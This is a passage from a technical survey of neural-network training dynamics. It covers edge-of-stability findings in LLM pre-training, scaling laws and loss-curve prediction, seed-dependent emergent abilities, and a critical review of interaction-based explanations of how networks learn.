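Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more directly whether models train at the edge. They pre-trained language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters using AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. They counted a model as at the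 edge if the simulation stayed bounded at the learning rate actually in use but diverged at a slightly higher one. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the rate in use and diverged at 1.2 times.

Before running the simulations, the group added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative curvature. After the opening phase of training, the most negative curvature was at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature, but it was always present. The correction was needed because gradient descent diverges at every learning rate on a quadratic loss with negative curvature, whereas the real models trained stably.

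Many but not all checkpoints were at the edge. In one series of runs, models spent more of their training at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with batches of 256. With smaller batches, the simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate the group tried. Training also left the edge when the learning rate fell, as it usually does towards the end of pre-training. Training could return to the edge after a moderate cut, but after a large enough cut it stayed away for the rest of the observed run.

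Very high learning rates had the opposite effect. At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated critical rate was on average about a tenth of the rate in use. The quadratic approximation had predicted that training would diverge, but the models instead finished with a higher loss.

Cai and colleagues also compared five text datasets. On datasets where training needed larger batches to reach the edge of stability, large batches also tended to give a nearly optimal final loss. This relation could help in choosing a batch size, but five datasets are too few to establish it. The edge of stability does occur at this scale, but an engineer can't assume that a given run is at the edge without knowing its batch size and learning rate schedule.

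### Why does the sharpness rise?

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising but not why it rises in the first place, and the central flow takes this tendency as given. The two-weight network may show why. When it starts with balanced weights, its sharpness first falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and then climbs to 2. The output is proportional to ab, so a change in a has a larger effect when b is large. As both weights grow to fit the target, the output becomes more sensitive to each of them, and the loss curves more sharply.

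The behaviour of larger networks fits this account but doesn't prove it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found less sharpening in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. Sharpening disappears in the infinite-width limit with a fixed kernel, because the weights hardly move. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is stronger with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger minibatches.

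Proofs exist for special cases. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites results for two-layer linear networks and for regression models that are quadratic in their weights. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) adds a proof for a small ReLU classifier, but it holds only for learning rates of at least 0.9 and a narrow range of starting weights. The classifier's sharpness rises because some examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the loss is more curved. This mechanism differs from the one in the two-weight network, so progressive sharpening may not have a single cause.

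*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that for sharpening to occur, the sharpness at which training would stabilise must be higher than the initial sharpness, and the effective learning rate must be low enough for sharpness to rise. This condition could help predict whether a run will reach the edge of stability, but researchers would still need to explain what determines the stabilised value for a particular network and dataset.

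It is also unclear how sharpness relates to the function a network learns. The central flow treats the loss as a black box, so it doesn't identify which layers raise the sharpness or which examples the network would learn differently at a lower learning rate.

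## The loss curve as a summary

Training already produces the loss, whereas measuring the sharpness of a large network takes extra computation, so engineers monitor a run mainly by plotting its loss against the number of steps. For large language models, researchers can predict much of this curve before the run starts. The curve is harder to interpret than to predict, because the loss is an average over many examples and can stay flat or fall smoothly while the network acquires individual abilities one by one.

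### Power laws for the final loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the final loss of a language model falls as a power law in the size of the model and of its dataset, as *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) recounts. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

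L = L₀ + A/D^a + B/N^b.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (text fragments) the model trains on. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit all five constants to a series of finished runs.

The exponents a and b determine how much adding data or enlarging the model will help. If a is 0.5, four times as much data halves the data term. If a is 0.1, halving that term takes 1,024 times as much data.

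Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the budget fixes the product of the parameter count N and the token count D. They found that N and D should grow roughly in proportion. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratio as about 20 tokens per parameter. With a hundred times the budget, the model and its training text should therefore each be about ten times as large.

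### How far the exponents transfer

The power-law form holds more widely than any particular pair of exponents. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) collects comparisons in which researchers changed one part of the training setup at a time. In machine translation, the data exponent hardly changed across the architectures tested, or when the data was filtered or had random noise added, but it got worse when the training text included machine-generated translations. For networks that predict the forces between atoms, the exponents depended on the architecture, even with the same data and task. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) also finds exponents that vary with depth and tend to rise with network size.

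Theorists disagree about where the exponents come from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two properties of a text. The derivation has three steps:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). Sampling noise in a dataset of D tokens shrinks as D^(−1/2). The model can only use correlations stronger than the noise, so it can look back about D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
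2. The next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
3. Putting the distance from step 1 into step 2 gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a dataset of machine-written children's stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, a hundred times as much data would let a model use text from ten times as far back, and with γ = 0.325 its excess loss would fall by about half. The predicted exponents closely matched those of transformers trained from scratch on the two datasets, particularly with long contexts.

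The theory covers only runs in which data is the bottleneck. It also assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within its reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect of shallow networks or kernel methods. Counting long token sequences directly would take far too much text, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models. This means one still has to train a good model on a dataset before applying the formula to it.

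*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general features such as the softmax function fix the exponents, while details of the data and architecture mainly change the coefficients. It derives an exponent of 1/3 for the loss that remains because training is incomplete. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate an exponent for a different case, so both could be right. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the data exponent fell steadily as the training data became more complex, from simple word-pair statistics to natural language, which counts against a fixed data exponent. It also obtains power-law losses from data that contain no power laws, so a power law in the loss doesn't by itself imply one in the data. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

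### Whole curves that coincide

The final loss is only one point on the curve. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared the curves of models of different sizes, each trained for the length that makes best use of its computation. They rescaled every curve by

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀),

where x is the fraction of the run completed. All the rescaled curves end at 1. If L₀ is 2 and a run ends at a loss of 2.5, then a loss of 3 earlier in the run becomes ℓ = 2.

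The group trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the next part of a small image, and fully connected networks on an artificial regression task. Within each task, the rescaled curves from different sizes nearly coincided, which the group calls collapse. At a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed about as much as unscaled curves from different seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, they differed less than that, in some cases for the last half of training.

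This is possible because each run's loss is divided by its own final loss. If chance makes a run's reducible loss (the part above L₀) 1 per cent too high at x = 0.8 and 0.9 per cent too high at the end, the rescaled value at x = 0.8 is off by only about 0.1 per cent. A falling learning rate adds little new noise late in the run, so the two errors stay similar.

The power-law formula explains why the curves have the same shape. Suppose that, at a constant learning rate, the formula also holds during a run, with D as the number of tokens so far. Minimising the loss for a fixed product ND gives

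a·A/D^a = b·B/N^b.

At the end of every optimal run, the data term is thus b/a times the size term, however large the model. Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

ℓ(x) = (b·x^(−a) + a) / (a + b),

which no longer contains N. With a = b = 0.5, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after a quarter of its run.

The collapse fails if the training recipe changes with size in the wrong way. When the fully connected networks used one learning rate for all widths, instead of the maximal update parameterisation, their curves no longer coincided, even among small networks with nearly identical final losses. In the chess experiment, the best training length grew as N^1.02, and making the training length grow as N^1.2 instead also prevented the collapse. In the image experiment, subtracting a value far from L₀ had the same effect.

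Bergsma and colleagues found collapse in language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, though they divided by the final loss without subtracting L₀. Three things had to match across sizes: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the fraction of the run over which AdamW in effect averages its updates. That fraction is 1/(ηλT) for learning rate η, weight decay λ and T steps. The published curves of Meta's Llama-2 language models don't collapse, because the models differ in tokens per parameter and in this fraction. *Abra* (2026) reports collapse in image generators too, after the first 15 per cent of training.

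A small model's curve can therefore serve as a reference for a large run. In one 1.8-billion-parameter run, the smoothed loss rose visibly only after 90 per cent of training, but the rescaled curve had begun to diverge from the reference at about 60 per cent. The job had restarted on a different allocation of hardware at that point, and the researchers traced the problem to a numerical fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes. They also used reference curves to choose a nearly optimal weight decay after 10 to 30 per cent of training.

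### Predicting the curve from the learning rate

A reference curve is valid for only one shape of learning-rate schedule. Luo and colleagues wanted a formula that would also cover schedules nobody had tried. They start from the sum of all learning rates so far, S(t). For small steps this sum is the time that has passed in gradient flow, so runs with the same sum should have similar losses. A correction R(t) accounts for the effect of lowering the rate:

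L(t) = L₀ + A/S(t)^a − R(t).

Each cut in the learning rate adds to R in proportion to the size of the cut, and the benefit grows gradually over later steps before leveling off. If we picture the loss surface as a valley, a lower rate lets the weights settle closer to the floor.

The group fitted the formula's seven constants to three runs for each model size: one with a constant learning rate, one with the rate lowered along a cosine curve, and one with the rate cut once. They then predicted the loss curves for other schedules and for runs three times as long.

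| Parameters | Mean absolute error in the loss | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 99.75% |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 99.82% |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 99.71% |

Changing only the seed of a 25-million-parameter model changed its loss by about 0.001, so the prediction error is roughly four times the seed noise. Luo and colleagues derived the formula for falling learning rates, but it also worked for schedules in which the rate rose again. It was less accurate at higher peak learning rates, and its predictions were slightly off in long runs. Luo and colleagues also derive a similar formula for a quadratic loss with suitable power laws in its curvature and noise. This second formula lacks one dependence on the current learning rate, perhaps because a quadratic loss has fixed curvature, while the curvature of a real network adapts to the learning rate.

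The later paper *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* derives the same kind of law for the whole loss curve in a solvable model, regression with fixed features. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this result to design schedules. The sum of the learning rates determines how much of the target the model learns, so for a given sum the designer only has to choose when to use high rates, with the aim of leaving as little noise as possible at the end. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that a law fitted to some methods of controlling the size of the weights also holds for another method if one adjusts the learning rate for the size of the weights.

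The current loss alone doesn't determine the next one in any of these laws. Two runs can have the same loss at different learning rates, and the loss of the run with the higher rate can fall further when the rate is cut. The current loss nearly determines later losses only when combined with the past and planned learning rates and with constants fitted to earlier runs.

### Progress under a flat loss

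These laws describe the loss on large, varied datasets. On a single task, the loss can stay level for a long time and then drop abruptly. In one parity problem, for example, each input is 50 random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a fixed three of them. Someone who knows only two of the three can do no better than guess, and there are 19,600 possible triples. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained various networks on parity problems like this and saw no improvement for many steps, then a sudden jump.

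Barak and colleagues show that the gradient favours the right three inputs from early on, so training doesn't find them by random search. For the weight on a given input, the gradient depends on the correct answer multiplied by that input. If the input is one of the three, it cancels and leaves the product of the other two. If it isn't, the result is a product of four inputs. A neuron's response is usually more strongly correlated with a product of two inputs than with a product of four, so the three right weights get a larger update at each step and grow steadily while the network's answers are still no better than guesses.

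Similarly, during the plateau in Saad and Solla's student–teacher networks, small differences between the student's units grew exponentially while the error hardly moved. In both cases, the loss alone would not have shown the progress, though someone who knew which weights to watch could have seen it.

### A smooth curve made of sudden steps

The total loss can follow a smooth power law even when performance on single tasks jumps suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, that the network learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that the frequencies at which skills are needed follow a power law.

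Suppose that a fraction of examples proportional to k^(−1.5) needs skill k, and that an example costs 1 unit of loss until the network has the skill and nothing afterwards. The loss after n skills is the total frequency of all the others. For large n, one can replace the sum by an integral:

∑ k^(−1.5) over k > n ≈ ∫ k^(−1.5) dk from n to ∞ = 2n^(−0.5).

The frequencies must add up to 1, so we divide by their sum, 2.61. The remaining loss is then about 0.77/√n.

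| Skills learned | Loss left | Share of that loss removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.617 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.236 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.05% |

When the network learns the 101st skill, it goes from failing every example that needs that skill to solving them all, but the total loss falls by only half a per cent. On a plot, the thousands of small drops merge into a smooth curve.

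Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of language models to sort the models' predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law that the measured exponent requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the skill-based model predicts the exponent for network size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The smooth loss curve can't show whether a network learns separate skills, because a network that improved gradually at everything could produce the same curve.

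### Equal losses and different abilities

Whether a network has a particular skill can also depend on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. One-layer models were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sums. With three layers, the runs began to split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

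This matters for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four successively larger sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size will often see a sharp jump, and its position will depend on the random seeds. Some critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a continuous measure based on the loss, and the addition runs still fell into two groups.

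Training a large language model hundreds of times would take too much computation, so the group approximated this by taking openly available Qwen2.5 models, randomizing the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and continuing training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the required form. With 10 per cent exam questions, some stayed near zero while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing among four options. With more than 20 per cent exam questions, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or above. So did all copies of a model three times as large with only 10 per cent exam questions.

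In the 10 per cent mixture, the 80 copies also fell into separate groups by their loss on the exam questions. But the distribution of their overall training loss had a single smooth peak, so nobody could use it to sort the copies into those groups. The copies shared nearly all their pre-trained weights, and much of the split came from the answer format, so the experiment doesn't show how much full pre-training runs would differ in knowledge.

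In another experiment, 80 small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. On new sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer networks followed the grammatical rule every time, and some never did. Three-layer networks showed no such split, and most followed the grammatical rule around 70 per cent of the time.

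Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that models with similar scores on an ordinary test set generalised very differently to other examples. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) reported such differences on a range of stress tests, and Juneja and colleagues (2023) found that runs can cluster by the shortcuts they use. These results are compatible with Jordan's finding that repeated runs have nearly the same true accuracy, because his finding concerns new images of the same kind as the training images. We can rarely tell from such images which of two rules a network has learned if both give the right answer on them.

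### Questions the loss curve can answer

Luo and colleagues used their formula to search for a better learning-rate schedule, adjusting the rate at every step to minimise the predicted final loss. The new schedule held the rate high for most of the run and then lowered it almost to zero. In real training, it beat the usual cosine schedule by more than 0.02 in loss, about 20 times the variation between random seeds. The loss was enough for this purpose, as it is for dividing a budget between parameters and data or detecting a faulty run.

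The lower loss didn't determine which abilities would improve. Accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.7 per cent on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, but stayed at 65.1 per cent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Predicting such differences, or how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs, requires measurements that separate the examples the loss averages together. When training has stalled, telling whether the model is about to improve or is stuck also requires measurements from inside the network.

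## Interactions between inputs as a summary of learning

The average loss does not show which parts of a single input affect the network's answer together. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "it was raining cats and dogs outside", where "raining cats and dogs" means heavy rain, although "cats" and "dogs" separately have nothing to do with weather. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University calls such joint effects interactions and proposes to describe training as the growth and decline of a small number of them.

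### Masking and AND interactions

An input has n variables, such as patches of an image or words of a sentence. Masking a variable means replacing it with a fixed baseline value, for example zero, the average over the dataset, or a special blank token. The network's output when the variables in the set L keep their real values and the rest are masked is v(L). This output must be a single number, and the group usually uses the log odds of the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that answer.

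The AND interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L),

where |S|, the number of variables in S, is the order of the interaction. The alternating signs remove whatever smaller groups already contribute. Take two variables with v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 5. Then I({1}) = I({2}) = 1, and

I({1,2}) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

The two variables contribute 1 each on their own and another 3 when both are present. Masking either one removes the extra 3.

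The formula comes from game theory, where it is called the Harsanyi dividend. It measures what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller coalitions within it. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), the group applied it to neural networks by treating the input variables as players and the output as their payoff.

### OR interactions

In a film review that contains both "disappointing" and "uninspiring", either word may be enough to signal a negative opinion. Suppose the output is 0 with both words masked and 1 in the other three cases. The AND interactions are then 1, 1 and −1, where the −1 corrects for counting the same message twice. A single OR interaction of strength 1 gives the same outputs, because it adds its effect whenever at least one of its variables is present. With N for the set of all variables, its formula is

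I_or(S) = −Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L).

Allowing both kinds makes the description shorter but no longer unique. The outputs 0, 1, 1 and 5 from the first example also have an exact description with only OR interactions, namely 4, 4 and −3. So one could say that the two variables reinforce each other by 3 or that they overlap by 3.

To choose, the group splits each output into one part for AND interactions and another for OR interactions, and looks for the split that minimizes the total size of all the interactions. Here the total is 5 for the AND description and 11 for the OR description. No mixture can have a total below 5, since the effects have to add up to 5 when nothing is masked.

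### Exact matching and sparsity

With ten variables, there are 1,024 ways to mask an input and 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. For any masked version, the interactions it triggers add up to exactly the network's output. This is an algebraic identity, though the group calls it universal matching and treats it as a guarantee that the interactions are faithful to the network. The outputs 0, 1, 1 and 5 can be rewritten as a starting value of 0 and the interactions 1, 1 and 3, and four random numbers could be rewritten in the same way.

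The algebra does not guarantee that most interactions will be close to zero, so this sparsity can count as evidence. It should be measured against 1,024 interactions rather than 2,048, because AND interactions alone can match every output.

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) counted the interactions larger than about 2 per cent of the typical change in output between a fully masked and an unmasked input. The average number of these interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across image networks, a network for three-dimensional shapes, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997.

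This reduction is large and did not depend much on the size of the network. But structure simpler than the "symbolic patterns" of the paper's title can also produce it. Ten variables have ten individual effects and 45 pairs, so any function in which variables act only alone or in pairs needs at most 55 interactions. The group's networks also had some higher-order interactions, but the sparsity mainly indicates that their outputs change in a fairly simple way when inputs are masked.

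The group has also tried to prove that sparsity should be expected. Its earlier proof, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), needs three conditions: the network has no interactions above some order, its average output rises as more variables become visible, and masking does not reduce that average too quickly. Under these conditions, the number of sizeable interactions grows at most as a power of n, while the number of possible interactions doubles with each added variable. But the first condition assumes part of the conclusion. The group's papers also give different ranges for the power, from 0.9–1.2 to 1.9–2.2. For ten variables, that means anywhere from about 10 to about 100 interactions, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

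The 2026 paper drops the first condition and requires only that the average output rise steadily and smoothly as more variables become visible. But large interactions of opposite sign can cancel in an average, so this requirement can't rule them out. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much the interactions cancel, on a scale from 0 (completely) to 1 (not at all), and found a mean of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for convolutional networks. They did not derive these values, so the argument for sparsity still depends partly on measurement.

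### Five kinds of history

Interactions between image patches or words can differ completely from one checkpoint to the next, so they are hard to follow through training. In *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded how a layer about halfway through the network responded to an input at each checkpoint, applied PCA to these responses, and used the ten leading components as the variables instead of patches or words. To mask a component, they set it to the value it has for the average training input, and the later layers then calculate the output. All the checkpoints share the same ten components, so one can plot the strength of each interaction over the whole run.

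The share of variance in ten components is a weak test of how well they summarise a layer with hundreds or thousands of signals, because even a long random walk would have about 94 per cent of its variance in its first ten. A better test is whether the network still works when it receives only those ten components. On samples of 100 inputs, accuracy hardly changed for most networks. It fell from 98 to 97 per cent for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and the largest drop was from 95 to 90 per cent, for a fully connected network on census data.

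Ren and colleagues report that fewer than 60 of the 2,048 possible interactions were usually enough to approximate the output on masked inputs. They illustrate this with one input from each of three networks and average the errors over 50 neighbouring masked versions, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. They also counted how many interactions it took to come within 10 per cent of the unmasked output. Most networks needed less than a tenth of the 2,048, but the average ranged from 0.3 per cent (about 6 interactions) to 30.9 per cent (about 630), so 60 is at best a typical number.

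Next they took the 100 interactions that were strongest at any point in training and sorted their histories into five types:

- "Reliable" interactions grow fairly steadily throughout training.
- "Withdrawn" interactions grow and later shrink.
- "Forgotten" interactions are already noticeable at the start and fade.
- "Betraying" interactions change sign, so they first favour an answer and later count against it, or the reverse.
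- "Fluctuating" interactions keep moving around zero.

| Network and data | Reliable | Withdrawn | Forgotten | Betraying | Fluctuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 49.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| VGG-11, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 44.2 | 21.4 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
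| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 4.0 | 39.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 33.6 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 38.8 |

About half of the strongest interactions grew steadily when ResNet-20 learned digits, but only 4% did when ResNet-18 learned Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. This fits the idea that harder tasks involve more trial and error, although the architectures also differ. On the same data, ResNet-20 had about five more reliable interactions than VGG-11. Ren and colleagues suggest that residual connections make the signals more stable. However, they average over inputs but not over random seeds, and a different seed might change the counts by as much.

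The sorting is also less natural than the group claims. A curve that rises, dips and rises again without changing sign fits none of the formal definitions. Yet every row of the table adds up to 100, so either no such curve occurred or the sorting was looser than the definitions.

### Simple interactions before complex ones

The group's best-known finding is about the order of interactions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet, AlexNet and several VGG networks on images, two small BERT models on film reviews, and DGCNN on three-dimensional shapes of objects. They used patches, words or clusters of points as variables, ten at a time, and added up the strength of the interactions of each order.

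Before training, interactions of medium order were strongest. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank while low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually higher order. The second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The starting pattern arises mostly because variables can form more groups of middling size than very small or very large ones. Ten variables, for example, form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one and one group of ten. If an untrained network's interactions are random and about equally large, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof, the middle orders therefore have the largest total.

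The timing also partly follows from how the phases were defined, because they set the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the loss gap began to grow. They found that most networks had almost only low-order interactions just before that epoch and gained higher orders after it. This still connects order with overfitting, but the two phases don't provide independent evidence of when overfitting starts.

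This sequence resembles the one from simple to detailed statistics of the data, but a network can have an interaction between ten patches even if its training images contain no tenth-order pattern.

The claim that high-order interactions are a sign of overfitting goes back to *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023). Zhang and colleagues tested it by comparing the average interactions on training images with those on test images of the same class. The similarity fell as the order rose. They also gave 0.17 per cent of the training examples wrong labels, and the networks used interactions of much higher order for these examples than for ordinary ones.

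The second test is more convincing, because a network can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. The result of the first could also come from noise. An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output contains an independent error, the typical error of the interaction is 2^(k/2) times as large, which is a factor of 32 at order ten. High-order interactions would therefore differ more between training and test images than low-order ones do, even if the network treated both sets of images the same way.

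He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, trained a second network on the test data and counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also large, with the same sign, in the second. They used this criterion to describe three phases of learning. In the first, the network loses random interactions and gains a few simple ones. In the second, it gains more complex ones that generalise less well, while the test loss still falls. In the third, most new interactions fail to generalise, and the test loss may rise. The 2026 paper describes two phases again, so the number seems to depend on how one divides a gradual change.

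That paper repeats the comparison with two VGG-16 networks trained on separate halves of Tiny ImageNet. Measured by strength, more than 70 per cent of the first-order interactions generalised, compared with about 33 per cent of the sixth-order ones. Some agreement would occur by chance. If nearly every individual patch has a large effect, two unrelated networks would agree on the sign of that effect about half the time, whereas few groups of six patches would have large effects in both. The real difference between the orders may therefore be smaller than these percentages suggest.

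The group's most recent work on overfitting covers more than the order of interactions. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports that complex interactions with opposite signs appear in the overfitting phase and offset one another. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the interactions a network gains while overfitting are mostly of medium order, as in an untrained network. But they measure the gain as the absolute difference between two distributions, so a loss of strength also counts as a gain.

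### A regression model of the two phases

A paper led by a different Ren gives a theory of this sequence. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, say that they prove the two-phase dynamics. What they analyse is a simplified model of training on one input, which they build in three steps:

1. They write the output on each masked version as a sum of interactions, using the identity described above.
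2. They treat training as a linear regression towards the interactions of the finished network.
3. They assume that noise in the parameters disturbs the triggering of each interaction, and that this noise fades during training. The disturbances are independent, and their variance is 2^k σ² for an interaction of order k.

Averaging over the noise adds a penalty to the squared error. The interactions at a given moment minimise

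average over masked inputs of (target − prediction)² + Σ 2^k σ² w²,

where the sum runs over all the interactions and w is the strength of each. The penalty doubles with each order, so strong noise suppresses complex interactions most. The two-variable example, with final interactions of 1, 1 and 3, shows the effect:

| Noise σ² | Each single effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
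| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 2.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

As the noise fades, the single effects grow first. They overshoot because they temporarily account for part of the joint effect, then shrink as the joint effect grows. With ten variables, the penalty on the interaction of all ten is 512 times the penalty on a single effect.

Ren and colleagues tested the model on AlexNet and VGG with four image datasets, on the two BERT models with film reviews, and on DGCNN with three-dimensional shapes. The predicted distribution over orders closely matched the measured one during the second phase. But they took the target interactions from the finished network and chose the noise level at each epoch to give the best match. The model therefore describes how complexity grows with a single adjustable number per epoch, which is a real simplification, but it can't forecast a training run. It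 also doesn't derive the noise from the update rule. They explain the first phase only in words, saying that the solution for strong noise replaces the random initial interactions.

They suggest using the rise of high-order interactions to spot overfitting on individual training examples. Engineers could then remove those examples or stop training on them early. This requires only the measured interactions, not the theory, so it may be the more useful part of the work.

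### What masking leaves undecided

The interactions depend on the baseline value that replaces a masked variable. Take the function f = x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3). With a baseline of 0 for both variables, the output is 6 when both are visible and 0 otherwise, so the whole output is a joint effect of 6. With a baseline of 1, the four outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The single effects are then 1 and 2, and the joint effect is only 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so low-order terms now account for most of the output.

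The group has used zeros, averages, a mask token and other baselines in different experiments, so the results are not always comparable. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), it also looked for better baseline values for the Shapley value, a related measure that divides a payoff among single players. A network may also respond strangely to a partly blanked image simply because it was never trained on one.

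The choice of variables also matters. Finding every interaction among n variables takes 2^n outputs. An image divided into an 8 by 8 grid has 64 patches, which would require about 18 billion billion outputs, so the experiments sample ten patches and leave the others visible. A "high-order" interaction is therefore one between most of those ten. In the study of the five histories, the variables can't be computed until the run ends, because PCA uses all the checkpoints.

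Critics of after-the-fact explanations in general, such as Cynthia Rudin, have warned that inaccurate explanations can do harm when people rely on them for important decisions. Ren and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that two models can agree on outputs while using different reasoning. They reply that interactions match the outputs on every masked version, are few, and recur across inputs and networks. They add that only the alternating signs in the formula give exact matching. This is true for AND interactions alone, but when OR interactions are also allowed, many exact descriptions exist, and the group has to choose one by its size.

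Its papers are more cautious about what the interactions mean. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that a large interaction is a meaningful concept, and relies on experiments instead. The 2025 study of histories describes its interactions as having mixed semantics. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of the network's function and are not fully equivalent to it, but defended them as a concise view of that function.

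### From one input to a whole network

Each list of interactions covers only one input and its masked versions. Sixty interactions for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would be 600,000 numbers, more than ResNet-20's roughly 270,000 weights. The description is compact only if inputs share interactions.

There is some evidence that the same interactions recur across inputs of a class. Zhang and colleagues labelled nine parts of the face, such as the nose and the eyes, in 50 photographs of people with glasses. A list of the 100 most common interactions included on average 83 per cent of the large interactions in a photograph. For motorbikes divided into nine parts, the equivalent list included 69 per cent. Each list covers a single class and records only which parts interact, while the strengths of the interactions still vary from one input to the next.

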